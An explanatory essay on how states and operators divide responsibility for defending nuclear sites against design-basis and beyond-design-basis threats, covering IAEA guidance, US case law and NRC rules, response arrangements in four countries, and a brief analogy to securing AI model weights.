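# Threats beyond the design basis: how operators and states divide the defence of nuclear sites and AI model weights

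## What is a design basis threat, and what lies beyond it?

A nuclear power plant often belongs to a private company. The company can hire guards, build fences and vet its staff, but it cannot defeat an army, and few governments would let it own the weapons it would need. The site must still be defended, because a successful attack could expose the public to radioactive material. Governments therefore specify which attackers the company must be able to stop. This description is the design basis threat (DBT). A stronger attacker is a threat beyond the DBT, and the state has the main duty to deal with it.

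Most of the vocabulary comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental organisation for civil nuclear energy. Its guidance does not bind states, though many have incorporated it into their own regulations. The central text is a 2011 set of recommendations (INFCIRC/225/Rev. 5), and longer guides explain how to carry them out.

Physical protection means the barriers, sensors, guards and procedures that prevent theft of nuclear material or sabotage of a nuclear facility. The IAEA's *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2018) describes it as a system of detection, delay and response: sensors detect intruders, barriers slow them down, and armed people arrive before they finish. The IAEA's *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat* (2009) uses "operator" to mean any person or organisation authorised, normally by a licence,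 to use, store or transport nuclear or radioactive material. The 2011 definitions in the workshop document *A State's Physical Protection Regime* describe a competent authority as a government body the state has designated to carry out one or more nuclear security functions. The nuclear regulator is the obvious example, but police forces and armies can be competent authorities too.

The glossary of the IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) defines a design basis threat (DBT) as the "attributes and characteristics of potential insider and/or external adversaries" who might attempt theft or sabotage, and against whom the operator or regulator designs and evaluates a physical protection system. A DBT therefore lists people, equipment and skills. It does not describe a real group or include attack scenarios, which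 the operator develops from it afterwards.

Two of the principles behind the 2011 recommendations are in tension, because one makes the state responsible for the whole physical protection regime while another gives the licence holder prime responsibility for implementing it. The IAEA's 2018 guide reconciles them by having the state set the rules, assign the work and accept the residual risk if the system fails.

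### From threat assessment to DBT

A design basis threat is based on a national threat assessment, in which intelligence services, police, the military, customs and the regulator pool what they know about anyone who might attack a nuclear site. Under the IAEA's 2021 guide, they should consider at least twenty attributes of each adversary, including numbers, weapons, funding, computer skills, willingness to die, and the chance of insider help. They should also include credible capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, and look at threats to other critical infrastructure for comparison.

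A state could simply pass this assessment to the operator. The trouble is that intelligence has gaps and attackers change, so defences that fit only the currently known threats may fail against later ones. The assessment also contains secrets that the operator has no need to know. Officials therefore turn it into a DBT through five tasks:

1. Screening. The authority lists the targets where an attack could have unacceptable radiological consequences. It strikes out adversaries who lack the capability to cause them, and may then strike out those who show neither motive nor intention. Officials may not dismiss an attacker on the ground that the plant's present defences would stop him, since the operator could later remove those defences if nothing in the DBT called for them. They should also hesitate to dismiss a highly capable attacker who merely seems to lack a motive. They record their reasons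 and reconsider if new information arrives.
2. Collating. The remaining adversaries go into types, such as terrorists or criminals, and each type gets attributes that could realistically occur together. Combining the numbers of one group with the money of another and the insider of a third would produce an attacker who does not exist.
3. Adjusting for policy. Money and politics enter here, and the assumed attacker may grow or shrink.
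4. Tailoring. The authority fits the description to a particular site: its location, design features, working practices and local threats. For transport it looks at routes and vehicles.
5. Finalising. Other authorities and affected parties comment. One competent authority then decides on the content and answers for it.

A DBT can be quite short. The IAEA's model DBT, at the back of the guide, is a blank form with one column for armed attackers and one for unarmed ones, and spaces for their number, funding, explosives, tools, software and ability to influence the supply chain. States treat a completed DBT as sensitive information because an attacker who read it would know what capabilities to exceed, so outsiders can seldom check which threats a given state's DBT covers.

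The policy adjustment can change the assumed attacker even when the intelligence stays the same. Out of conservatism, a state may add capabilities to make up for uncertain data, to keep defences adequate as threats evolve, or as a precaution where it has little intelligence. The IAEA expects concern for the confidence of the public and of neighbouring states to raise the assumed capabilities too. Cost–benefit considerations lower them. Officials weigh the cost of reducing the risk against the plant's value to society and the damage a successful attack would cause. They also compare that cost with what society spends on protecting explosives, dangerous chemicals or other infrastructure with similar potential for harm.

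The division of responsibilities between the state and operators is an odd item among the factors that the IAEA expects to raise the level of attacker in a DBT. A state that reserves more of the defence for its own forces would presumably lower the DBT, since this removes the stronger attackers from it. The factor is new; the IAEA's 2009 guide did not list it among its policy factors. Including it means that a DBT partly reflects a decision about who should defend, so it is not purely an estimate of who might attack.

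Operators can inform that decision by telling the authority what a proposed DBT would cost and how it would affect operations and safety. The authority needs this information, but it comes from the party that would pay. In 2009 the IAEA warned that states should not understate the threat because of concern about costs, though it added that an unrealistically strong DBT might demand resources that nobody could sustain. The 2021 text has no equivalent warning against understating the threat.

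How an operator uses the DBT depends on how the state regulates. In the performance-based approach, the regulator gives the operator the DBT, and the operator is responsible for designing defences that can defeat it. The IAEA advises states to consider basing their requirements on a DBT for the gravest risks, which are sabotage with potentially high radiological consequences and theft of Category I material, a category that includes two kilograms or more of unirradiated plutonium. For lesser risks, the regulator can prescribe the measures itself, using a less rigorous description of the threat (a "representative threat statement") that it need not share with the operator. Under pure prescription, the IAEA's 2018 guide explains, the operator is responsible for keeping each measure in working order, while the state is responsible for whether the measures are enough.

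### Where the operator's duty stops

The IAEA's 2021 guide divides responsibility between the operator and the state in paragraphs 6.27 and 6.28. A threat assessment will probably identify a broad range of adversary capabilities. The operator might lack the capabilities or resources to respond to all of them, so the state has to set a level above which the state is responsible for the response. DBTs describe only adversaries below that level. Above it, the operator "does not have prime responsibility", although it may still help to protect the site or limit the damage. In setting the level, the state balances "cost, operational impact and other considerations".

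Governments get almost no other help in setting the threshold. None of the five tasks is to set it, although every DBT depends on it. Under the two paragraphs, the threshold also depends only on the attackers' strength, so a militia and a foreign commando unit with the same capabilities would fall on the same side of it. US law also considers who the attackers are, because operators do not have to defend against an "enemy of the United States".

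The IAEA's 2009 guide gives both operators and state organisations responsibilities for defending against the attackers in the DBT, and leaves each country to decide how to divide them. Where the law reserves heavy weapons or lethal force for the police, the police may be the ones who stop an attack well within the DBT. An operator with "prime responsibility" must make sure that the defence works, but its employees need not do all the fighting.

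The guidance developed around the threat from non-state attackers. The 2021 guide lists terrorists, other criminals and extremists as potential adversaries, even though its examples of attacks from a distance include missiles and directed energy weapons. In *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), staff at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, acknowledge that state-level threats lie outside the IAEA's traditional remit, but argue that attacks on nuclear power plants in armed conflict have made it untenable to plan for terrorists alone.

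The IAEA is revising the 2011 recommendations, and NTI wants the supporting guides to set a minimum threat for all nuclear power plants and Category I material. The minimum would include a well-placed insider, a modest group of well-trained and well-armed outsiders who can operate as more than one team, and cooperation between the two. It would also cover evolving threats such as cyberattacks and drones, and plausible tactics that nobody has yet used. This minimum would make it harder for a state to write a DBT so weak that stopping any serious attacker falls to the state, but it would not settle how severe a threat the state itself must defend against.

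### The third band

In 2009 the IAEA had an answer to that. Two diagrams in the IAEA's 2009 guide arrange threats in a column from low capability to high, with two lines across it. The lower line marks the top of the DBT. The upper one marks the "maximum threat capabilities against which protection will be reasonably ensured". Between them the lines create three bands:

- The operator's band runs up to the DBT, and the operator has primary responsibility for it.
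- The state's band lies between the DBT and the maximum. The state has primary responsibility, and somebody must actually develop and deploy protection against these attackers.
- The unplanned band lies above the maximum. Nobody develops or assigns resources specifically against these attackers. The measures already in place should give "some inherent protection", in the way that a thick concrete building resists a blast whether or not anyone built it with bombs in mind.

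Under the 2009 method for deriving a DBT, the state set both lines. It screened the threats, translated them into representative attackers, and adjusted the result for policy. This produced the DBT and a separate list of threats that did not suit a DBT but against which the state still required protection. The state's band was empty if every threat up to the maximum suited the DBT. In that case, the operator's duty extended to the upper line, and nothing was planned beyond it.

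The IAEA's 2021 guide has one line where the older guide had two, and it drops the diagrams and the phrase about maximum capabilities. All that remains of the unplanned band is the phrase "some inherent protection" in paragraph 2.13, which now refers to what the operator's system may offer against any threat beyond the design basis. Even where the system offers some protection, the state needs to consider protection against such threats in its contingency plan and coordinate its response with the operator's. The next sentence has the state develop measures to counter these threats, with no upper limit on that duty if the text is read literally.

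The IAEA's stated reasons for the revision include consistent terminology and better treatment of cyberattacks, but they do not mention the removal of the unplanned band. That band presumably still exists, though it no longer has a name, because states have probably not since acquired the means to stop every attacker. In the same guide, the IAEA tells states to balance conservatism against cost, which will leave some attackers without a matching defence.

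Dropping the name loses something useful. The 2009 scheme required a government to decide, at least on paper, where its own protection ended, and an operator with access to that decision could learn that no one would come to its defence above a certain level of threat. The newer wording has a different advantage. Officials may neglect contingency plans for attackers they have formally decided not to defend against, although such plans can provide for evacuation or the recovery of stolen material even where no defence would hold. The three bands are still better for the narrower purpose of working out who has promised what.

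### Four attackers at an invented plant

Suppose a private company runs a state's only power reactor. The threat assessment describes domestic extremists who have mounted attacks with up to four gunmen. Ministry officials double that to eight because their intelligence on these groups is limited. The company replies that defending against eight would require a second armed team on every shift, and the ministry settles on six.

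The finished DBT for sabotage describes six people with automatic rifles and ten kilograms of explosives. They arrive by road, can split into two teams and have one passive insider who gives them information. They can use ready-made malware but cannot tamper with the supply chain. The government also plans its own protection against assaults by up to forty fighters and covert interference by foreign intelligence services, but it makes no plan to stop a neighbour's air force.

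| Attacker | Band under the IAEA's 2009 guide | Main responsibility under the IAEA's 2021 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Five extremists with rifles and eight kilograms of explosives, and a floor plan from a cleaner | Operator's | Operator |
| Thirty militia fighters with shoulder-fired missiles, from across the border | State's | State |
| A foreign intelligence service that alters control software at a supplier before delivery | State's | State |
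| A neighbouring state's air force with guided bombs | Unplanned | State, through its contingency plan |

Every attribute of the extremists falls within the DBT, so if they succeed, the company has failed in its duty. The militia is harder to classify. It plainly has the capability to attack, but its intentions are unknown, and the screening rules treat that as a weak reason for ignoring a threat. The ministry keeps the militia in the assessment but places it above the threshold, because national law does not let company guards carry weapons that could match it. The guards must still raise the alarm and delay the attackers for as long as they can.

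The intelligence service may not send anyone to the site, and it is beyond the DBT only because the ministry wrote "no" in the row on supply chains. If the ministry had written "yes", the company would be responsible for preventing the same operation by the same attacker. The two guides differ on how to treat the air force. Under the 2009 guide, the government could admit that it relied on the strength of the reactor building. The 2021 guide gives the government a duty that it cannot fulfil by defending the site, so it can only plan for the aftermath.

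These placements can change. The IAEA suggests a review every 12 to 18 months, and sooner after an event that changes the threat. If the extremists began to fly explosives over the fence, the ministry would have to decide whether to add drones to the DBT or keep its own forces responsible for stopping them.

### Model weights

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, now face a similar problem. Their most sensitive asset is a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model outside the developer's control. That makes the weights worth stealing for a foreign government, and no company can count on outlasting the money and patience of a government's intelligence services. If the thief then used the model for cyberattacks or weapons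 work, most of the victims would be outside the company, as they would be after sabotage at a reactor. The most likely attacker resembles the intelligence service in the example more than the thirty fighters at the fence, so guards and an army on call would be of limited use. RAND, a US research institute, has proposed five security levels for model weights, the top two of which concern state attackers. A developer could adopt any of these levels and still not know which attackers it must stop by itself and at what point its government would take over.

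## Why does US law spare operators from defending against enemy states?

Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), a company that applies for a reactor licence need not provide "design features or other measures" for the specific purpose of protecting the plant against an "enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The exemption covers sabotage as well as open attack, and also the effects of weapons that the United States itself uses or deploys in its defence. The rule, 10 CFR 50.13, is one sentence long. It does not define an enemy or give any other body the duty to protect the plant. The NRC's website still carried this text in October 2025, with the 1967 notice as its only source.

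The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), wrote the rule during a dispute over two reactors within reach of Cuba.

### Turkey Point

Early in 1966 Florida Power & Light applied to build the reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, who lived in Miami, asked to intervene because an attack on them, such as a bombing raid from Cuba, might affect him. He pointed to Cuba's closeness, its Communist government and the instability of its leader. He argued that the likelihood of an attack should be judged over the years the company expected to run the reactors, 1970 to 2011, rather than in 1967.

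The hearing board admitted Siegel, then asked the AEC whether it should consider enemy action. The AEC told it not to and enclosed a draft of the new rule, which it had approved less than two weeks earlier. When Siegel tried to cross-examine witnesses about protection against enemy attack, the board sustained the objections. The AEC upheld the construction permits in August 1967 and adopted the rule in September. Siegel, representing himself, challenged both in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia.

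The AEC defended its policy on practical grounds, arguing that nobody, least of all a civilian company, could predict how an enemy would attack or design a plant to withstand it. It said the country traditionally relied on its armed forces for such defence, with all citizens sharing the burden. Much of the relevant information was secret, and the AEC did not want to discuss the rest in public hearings. In the notice accompanying the rule, it added that a reactor's massive containment and rapid shutdown systems might help in an attack, although they were designed for accidents. It also noted that other vital industrial structures faced the same danger, a risk "shared by the nation as a whole".

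Judge McGowan (1968) recited these grounds in *Paul Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission*, but the court relied mostly on what Congress had intended. Congress had given the AEC unusually wide discretion in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 because it could not foresee the problems of a new industry. The Act required the AEC to consider "the common defense and security" and the health and safety of the public before it licensed a reactor. Siegel argued that these phrases covered enemy attack, but the court found no sign that Congress had meant them to. Congress meant the phrase about defense and security to stop industry from taking nuclear material that the military needed, to keep material in private hands safe from loss or diversion, and to deny it, along with classified information, to disloyal people. It wrote the phrase about health and safety with industrial accidents in mind.

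The court also reasoned that, if Siegel were right, every applicant would have to show that its plant was safe, now and for its entire life, from any attack a foreign enemy might make. The AEC had in effect decided that this burden would "stifle utterly" the peaceful use of atomic energy, and McGowan saw no conflict between that decision and the purposes of the Act. Congress could expect an applicant to prove its plant secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but it did not expect proof against whatever attack a foreign enemy might be capable of in 1984. Siegel's complaint about the hearing also failed, because the regulator could treat enemy attack as irrelevant and a board may exclude questions on such a subject.

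The court ruled that the AEC had discretion to leave enemy attack out of licensing, and the ruling may also have left it free to include it. The judges did not order any part of the government to defend Turkey Point, and they made no finding on whether the armed forces could stop an attack from Cuba.

### From three men on foot to a cyber attack

Many attackers are not enemies of the United States in any ordinary sense. The NRC issued its first DBT rule for power reactors, 10 CFR 73.1, in 1977, and its requirements were modest. According to a brief by the State of New York (2007), which was then suing over a later version of the rule, operators had to protect against three outsiders who came on foot, acted as one group, used hand-carried weapons and perhaps had help from one insider.

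In 1991 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a citizens' group, petitioned the NRC to add truck bombs and more attackers to the DBT. The NRC refused because it considered a truck bombing of a reactor extremely unlikely. Less than two years later, terrorists blew up a rented van under the World Trade Center, and in 1994 the NRC added vehicle bombs.

The nuclear industry objected that the 1967 rule exempted it from defending against such attacks. According to Judge Hall in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009), the NRC replied that building a vehicle barrier was far more practical than defending against a missile, and that the rule relieved companies only of work that belonged to the defence establishment. The industry had a fair argument that the World Trade Center bombers were an "other person" hostile to the United States, because they had ties to extremists in the Middle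 East, but the NRC decided the matter on practicality.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC raised its requirements by issuing orders directly to operators. Its orders of 29 April 2003 strengthened the DBT, and operators had to respond with larger guard forces, more patrols, vehicle checks further from the plant and stricter screening of staff. The NRC had not invited public comment. The advocacy group Public Citizen and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a community organisation in California, sued, arguing that the NRC had unlawfully revised a rule without the proper procedure. The suit became moot when the NRC agreed to hold a rulemaking.

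In August 2005, Congress added section 170E to the Atomic Energy Act, which required the NRC to revise the DBT and consider twelve factors in doing so. They included the events of September 11, large attacking forces in several teams, help from more than one employee, suicide attacks, large explosives, and threats from the water and the air. The NRC did not have to adopt every factor it considered. According to the State of New York, three of the five commissioners had already voted by late July to reject a petition for protection against aircraft. After the new law passed, the NRC deferred its answer to the petition.

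The final rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), describes a much stronger adversary than the three men of 1977. The attackers have military training, know which equipment to destroy and are willing to kill or be killed. They can come in one group or several, by land or water, with active or passive help from inside. They can combine an assault with a truck or boat bomb, and can also mount a cyber attack. The older text had allowed them weapons "up to and including" hand-held automatic ones. The NRC shortened this to "including", so hand-held automatic weapons are no longer the upper limit.

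The public text gives no number of attackers. Some commenters wanted at least nineteen, the number of hijackers on September 11. The NRC pointed out that one official US report treated the day as four separate hijackings, while another treated it as a single act by four teams. It said it had used a statistical analysis of hundreds of terrorist attacks, including the rare large ones, to help set the number. Details such as weapons and ammunition are in restricted guidance called adversary characteristics documents. The NRC can revise these documents without changing the rule, as long as the changes fit the rule's wording, so it can expand or narrow the DBT out of public view.

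### What a private guard force can defeat

The NRC limited the operator's duty to adversaries against which a private security force "can reasonably be expected to defend". What is reasonable depends largely on other laws. Guards generally have only the weapons that civilians may own, while the most powerful ones are reserved for the military and the police. The NRC thought it unreasonable to adopt a DBT that guards could defeat only with weapons they were not allowed to have. The limit can therefore rise if the law changes, and the 2005 legislation had already empowered the NRC to authorise more sophisticated weapons.

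Several commenters asked for a clear boundary between the duties of operators and the government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission answered that a set boundary was "neither possible nor desirable", and that it would rather encourage everyone to combine their forces. It expected guards to keep fighting an attacker stronger than the design basis threat, with "a graded reduction in effectiveness". Leaving the boundary open makes sense during an attack, when nobody should stop to work out whose job it is. It is less helpful to the people who plan and budget beforehand, because an agency with no defined share of the defence can always assume that another agency is handling it.

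The NRC also could not promise what the government would do, because it has no authority to put plant guards under federal control or to demand that the military deploy troops to a reactor. It decides which threats operators must defend against, but it cannot direct the government's defence against the rest. The NRC did not want a federal guard force either, estimating that one would need more than 7,000 new federal workers and might cost over $1 billion a year. It also feared confusion in an emergency if a reactor's guards and operating staff had different employers.

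### Aircraft

The NRC received 919 comments on its proposed rule, and about 820 of them asked for shields against aircraft. The best-known design was the "beamhenge", a ring of steel beams and cables set some distance from the buildings it protects. The danger was plausible, since the 9/11 Commission had reported that the man who planned the September 11 attacks originally meant to crash aircraft into nuclear power plants as well.

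The Nuclear Regulatory Commission nonetheless left aircraft out of the DBT. Stopping an attacking aircraft takes military weapons such as ground-based missiles. A company would need time to confirm that the aircraft was hostile and get permission to fire, and firing could harm people living nearby. The NRC therefore relied on aviation security and the armed forces to prevent an attack by aircraft, and on operators to limit the damage if one succeeded. It considered the damage-limiting measures sufficient and rejected the beamhenge.

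In its brief, the State of New York called the missiles a red herring, because neither it nor the petitioners had asked companies to shoot at anything. They wanted passive barriers, which a company may lawfully build, and the NRC had never found that building them was impractical. The state said the involvement of other agencies could not explain the decision either, because the NRC had included boat bombs and truck bombs in the DBT even though the Coast Guard deals with boats and the FBI with vehicle attacks. The state also argued that the reasonable-expectation test was new. In 1991 and 1994 the NRC had asked whether a threat was credible, but in 2007 it excluded attack by aircraft even though it accepted that such an attack was credible.

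Public Citizen and Mothers for Peace went back to court over the new rule, and in July 2009 they and New York lost in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Writing for the court, Judge Hall held that the test only stated the criterion the NRC had always used. Earlier versions of the DBT had included only attackers whom private guards could fight. Guards can fight people who drive up to a fence, but an aircraft is more like a missile than a truck, because only anti-aircraft weapons could engage it before it hits and no crew would survive to be fought afterwards. Because the NRC had excluded aircraft on that basis, it did not have to consider barriers in the same proceeding.

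The challengers also argued that a rule limited to what guards can handle might leave the public without the "adequate protection" that the Atomic Energy Act requires. Hall answered that adequate protection is not absolute protection, and that the NRC could count on what other agencies do. The NRC had worked with such agencies before. In March 2006, for example, it brought the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI together for a tabletop exercise on an aircraft attack.

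The decision is least convincing on barriers. A barrier against trucks is passive too, and it can stop a suicide bomber even if no guard gets the chance to engage him. Hall replied that the NRC had required vehicle barriers in 1994 out of prudence, not because they were necessary for adequate protection. By 2007, however, the NRC was justifying the whole revised DBT, including truck bombs, as necessary for adequate protection. The court applied a lenient standard, under which it had to decide only whether the NRC's choice was arbitrary, not whether it was the best one.

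Judge Thomas, one of the three judges, accepted the reasonable-expectation test but thought the NRC had failed it. He would have ruled for the challengers on aircraft because of the engineering evidence. The NRC cited its own studies of a limited number of plants, which found it unlikely that an airliner would both damage the core and cause a dangerous release. Thomas pointed out that the studies in the public record, some of which the NRC had commissioned, all concluded that some plants might not withstand an airliner crash. In one of them, Argonne National Laboratory warned in 1982 of "serious damage if not total meltdown" under certain conditions.

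### Was it really about money?

"Reasonable" can mean feasible or affordable, and the difference matters legally. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides how much protection is adequate, but may do so for measures beyond that level. If the reasonable-expectation test involved a hidden judgement about cost, part of the DBT was unlawful.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on the 2003 revision in 2006, and the State of New York quoted its findings to the court. NRC staff had asked the industry what a private force could reasonably defend against, what the new defences would cost and how long they would take. The staff then changed their draft in response to objections from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association. The commissioners made further significant changes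 based on their own policy judgements of what was reasonable. They did not all use the same criteria in deciding to remove certain attacker characteristics, and the GAO gave "cost or practicality of defensive measures" as an example of a criterion.

When commenters on the 2007 rule made the same charge, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied that cost defined the DBT. It said it had relied on threat assessments coordinated with law enforcement and intelligence agencies, on its own experience, and on the legal limits on guards. It conceded that cost might play a part in how operators implement the rule under the restricted guidance, which also contains the details of the attackers' weapons. Hall found no basis in the record for the charge. The challengers had argued that any limit on the size of a guard force must be based on cost, and she replied that maintaining a private "standing army"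 might not be feasible in the first place.

New York chose these quotations as a party to the lawsuit, and asking operators what their guards can do is not improper. The GAO's account is still awkward for the NRC, because NRC staff asked about feasibility and cost in the same consultation. The NRC also declined to publish detailed criteria for what is reasonable, saying they would restrict its judgement. Without such criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the NRC excluded an attacker because guards could not defeat him or because defeating him would have been expensive.

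### Who the attacker is, and what he can do

The 1967 rule exempts operators based on the attacker's identity, but the DBT is defined by capabilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission addressed this mismatch in 2007, after complaints from commenters. Some asked why a group like al-Qaeda was not an "enemy of the state", the usual shorthand for the attackers covered by the 1967 rule. Industry commenters argued that the DBT already described the largest threat a private force could face, so any increase would conflict with the exemption.

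The NRC replied that the DBT does not focus on the "identity, sponsorship, or nationality" of attackers, and that "beyond-DBT" and "enemy of the state" are "not equivalent concepts". It said the 1967 rule was primarily about attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. This reading makes the 1967 rule close to a rule about capability. It suits the bombers that worried Siegel but fits the wording badly, because the rule also names "sabotage" by an "other person", which does not require a military.

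Suppose a foreign government pays and arms a terrorist group, which sends six men with rifles to attack a site. They are arguably enemies of the United States, but if the DBT covers an attack of that size, the operator must be able to stop them. The two rules can coexist because the 1967 exemption covers only measures for the "specific purpose" of protection against an enemy, while guards hired to meet the DBT have the more general purpose of protecting the site, whoever attacks it. (This is an inference from the wording; the NRC did not make the argument.) If the same group arrives with weapons that no private guard may match, it is beyond the DBT, and so is a group of domestic extremists with those weapons and no foreign sponsor.

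The sponsor does not change what the operator has to do in either case, so the 1967 rule has little effect where the DBT applies. The rule may still limit how far the NRC can raise the DBT, but the NRC denies that raising it automatically conflicts with the rule.

Hall blurred the distinction again by holding that the rationale of the 1967 rule applies to terrorists in aircraft, even though the NRC had not relied on that rule to exclude them. In a footnote, she also limited the *Siegel* decision, which gave the regulator broad discretion to ignore enemy attack and sabotage. She wrote that this discretion "would not apply today", because the NRC has since adopted DBTs as part of adequate protection and Congress has passed section 170E. On that view, companies keep their exemption, but the NRC can no longer treat the danger as irrelevant.

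Neither case arose from a real attack, so the courts did not have to decide whether a company whose guards lost to six riflemen could escape blame by proving that a foreign government had sent the attackers. The NRC's explanation of the DBT suggests that the company could not.

Cyber attacks fit the scheme worst. The 2007 rule covers attackers who exploit weaknesses in a plant's computers to alter or destroy data, block access or stop equipment from working. The public text makes no exception for hackers who work for a government and sets no upper limit on their skill. Strong attackers were left to the state mainly because the law bars guards from owning the weapons needed to stop them, but no comparable law keeps a company from buying good computer security. An operator could therefore be responsible for stopping a foreign intelligence service online, while the army would be responsible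 for stopping the same country's commandos. The public cannot tell whether the NRC intends this, because the relevant guidance is not public.

Some of the AEC's original reasons hold up better than others. Impracticality is still a reason, now in the form of the reasonable-expectation test. Secrecy is a weaker reason than it was, because the NRC now gives restricted details of the threat to cleared people at the companies, who can plan against attackers that the public knows little about. Only the argument about sharing the burden really depends on who the attacker is. If a foreign government attacks a power plant to hurt the United States, it seems unfair that one company should pay for the defence. Under the DBT, the company must still defend against six riflemen even if a foreign government sent them. But a rule based on the attackers' sponsor would be hard to apply, because guards can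 see how many attackers there are and what they are carrying, while investigators may take months to find out who sent them.

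## Who responds when an attack exceeds the operator's duty?

Guards at a nuclear site cannot tell whether attackers are weaker or stronger than the design basis threat, so they fight whoever comes. If they start to lose, a better-armed force has to arrive in time, and both forces need to know who is in command. Some states keep their own armed responders away from the site until the operator calls for help, while others station them on site from the start.

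### Who carries the guns

| | Armed people on site | Who commands them | When they may use lethal force | When control passes to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Private guards | The operator's security supervisor | In self-defence, in defence of others, or where state law otherwise allows it | When police or the FBI arrive and take charge; there is no fixed moment |
| Britain | The Civil Nuclear Constabulary, a specialist police force | Its chief constable | When it is reasonable in the circumstances, as for other police | From the first shot, though local police normally take over the wider incident |
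| France | A platoon of gendarmes at each nuclear power plant | Gendarmerie officers | When it is absolutely necessary and proportionate, which can include defending the place they occupy | From the first shot, with the prefect directing the overall response |
| Russia | National Guard troops | Their own officers, under a director who answers to the president | To repel an armed or group attack on an important state facility, among other cases | From the first shot; command moves again if the security service declares a counter-terrorist operation |

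The American arrangement depends most on outside help. The Congressional Research Service's January 2014 report *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* recorded critics' objection that the required minimum of ten security personnel on duty at a plant was too low. The industry replied that more than 5,000 guards worked at 65 sites, about 75 per site across all shifts, and that local, state and federal forces would deal with an attack that overwhelmed the guards. The nearest of those forces may be a county sheriff's department, which the plant's regulator, the NRC, cannot order to arrive within a given time.

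The next levels of response above the sheriff are the state police, the National Guard if the governor calls it out, and the FBI, which leads the federal law enforcement response to terrorism. Federal troops come last. The Posse Comitatus Act generally keeps them out of law enforcement, although federal law lets the Attorney General ask the Secretary of Defense for help in an emergency involving nuclear material. The Justice and Defense Departments would then have to agree during the attack.

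In Britain private guards do not carry firearms, so the state must supply the armed response even to a weak attack. The Energy Act 2004 gives officers of the Civil Nuclear Constabulary police powers at the sites they guard and within five kilometres of them, and lets them go further to pursue people who have taken nuclear material. If the police need soldiers, ministers must approve, and the police commander then hands them control for a particular action and takes it back afterwards. The Metropolitan Police did this during the 1980 Iranian Embassy siege in London, signing control over to the SAS, an army special forces regiment, for the assault.

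The French gendarmerie, a police force whose members have military status, has platoons of roughly forty people at the nuclear plants. They train with the GIGN, the gendarmerie's national intervention unit, which would reinforce them in a serious attack. EDF, the state-owned utility, remains responsible for the fences, alarms and entry checks. Operators pay much of the cost of the British and French forces but do not command them.

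Russia posts troops on site. Its National Guard, which took over the Interior Ministry's troops in 2016, protects nuclear power plants alongside the guard service of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Russia also has the clearest handover of command of the four countries. Under a 2006 law, the Federal Security Service (FSB) can declare a counter-terrorist operation, and everyone who takes part must then obey the operation's commander.

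In the last three countries, when an attack exceeds the DBT, responsibility for the response passes between public bodies with similar legal powers. In the United States, it passes from a company to government during the fighting. The guards remain company employees even after the police take charge, and the arriving officers may not know the building or be able to tell guards from attackers. Joint training can reduce this problem, but a state that keeps its own people on site mostly avoids it.

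### Nine minutes of delay

Help of any kind has to arrive before the attackers finish. The IAEA explains this in its 2018 guide with two parallel timelines. One follows the attackers through the tasks they must complete, such as crossing the fence, breaking doors and placing charges. The other starts when a sensor or a person first detects them and ends when responders interrupt them. The defence can interrupt the attack only if:

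delay remaining after detection > response time

Delay counts only after the attackers have been detected, so a thick wall gives the responders no extra time if the attackers get through it unnoticed. Response time includes travel, but also the time it takes for somebody to look at the alarm, decide that it is real and call the responders, and for the responders to collect their weapons and get into position.

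In a hypothetical attack on a reactor, intruders trip a sensor at the inner fence, and the remaining barriers will delay them for 9 minutes before they can wreck the cooling pumps. On-site guards reach their firing positions in 3 minutes, with 6 minutes to spare. An off-site police unit needs 45 minutes, so it arrives 36 minutes after the pumps are destroyed. For the police to arrive in time, the operator would have to detect the intruders earlier, build stronger barriers, or persuade the police to base the unit closer, since better rifles or training for the police would not help.

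Responders who arrive in time may still lose. Analysts therefore multiply two probabilities:

P(effective) = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation)

P(interruption) is the chance that responders confront the attackers before they finish. P(neutralisation) is the chance that responders who do so then kill, capture or drive off the attackers. If the guards at the invented reactor have a 0.9 chance of the first and a 0.8 chance of the second, the result is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. About 28 attacks in 100 would succeed. (This is the chance of success once an attack has begun. It does not measure how likely an attack is.)

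An off-site unit that wins every fight it reaches has a P(neutralisation) of 1. But if it is 45 minutes away and the barriers last for 9 minutes, its P(interruption) is close to 0, and so is the product of the two. In that case, even the state's best soldiers cannot replace mediocre guards on site.

An attacker beyond the DBT lowers both probabilities. More explosives shorten the delay, and more gunmen make the guards likelier to lose. If P(interruption) fell to 0.8 and P(neutralisation) to 0.3, their product would be 0.24. The guards may then be most useful by delaying the attackers until the police arrive, even if they eventually lose. Suppose the barriers still last for 9 minutes, the guards engage at minute 3 and the police arrive at minute 45. The attackers have 6 minutes of work left, so the guards must keep them from doing it for more than 36 of the 42 minutes before the police arrive.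 This is the practical reason the NRC expects guards to fight on, since the state's forces are of little use without the extra delay.

These figures deserve some caution. Exercises can give a reasonable estimate of how guards perform against the attackers in the DBT, but an estimate for attackers nobody has practised against is closer to a guess. The IAEA also notes that it developed this design approach for attacks by outsiders. An insider can complete a sabotage in separate steps over a long period, so there may be no single moment from which to start timing.

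American plants may soon be able to rely more on outside forces. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would drop the minimum of ten armed responders and let a plant rely partly or solely on police or other off-site forces. A plant that relied solely on them would first need the Commission's approval. Under either option, a plant would have to analyse its own site and show that it still met the objective of protecting against the DBT.

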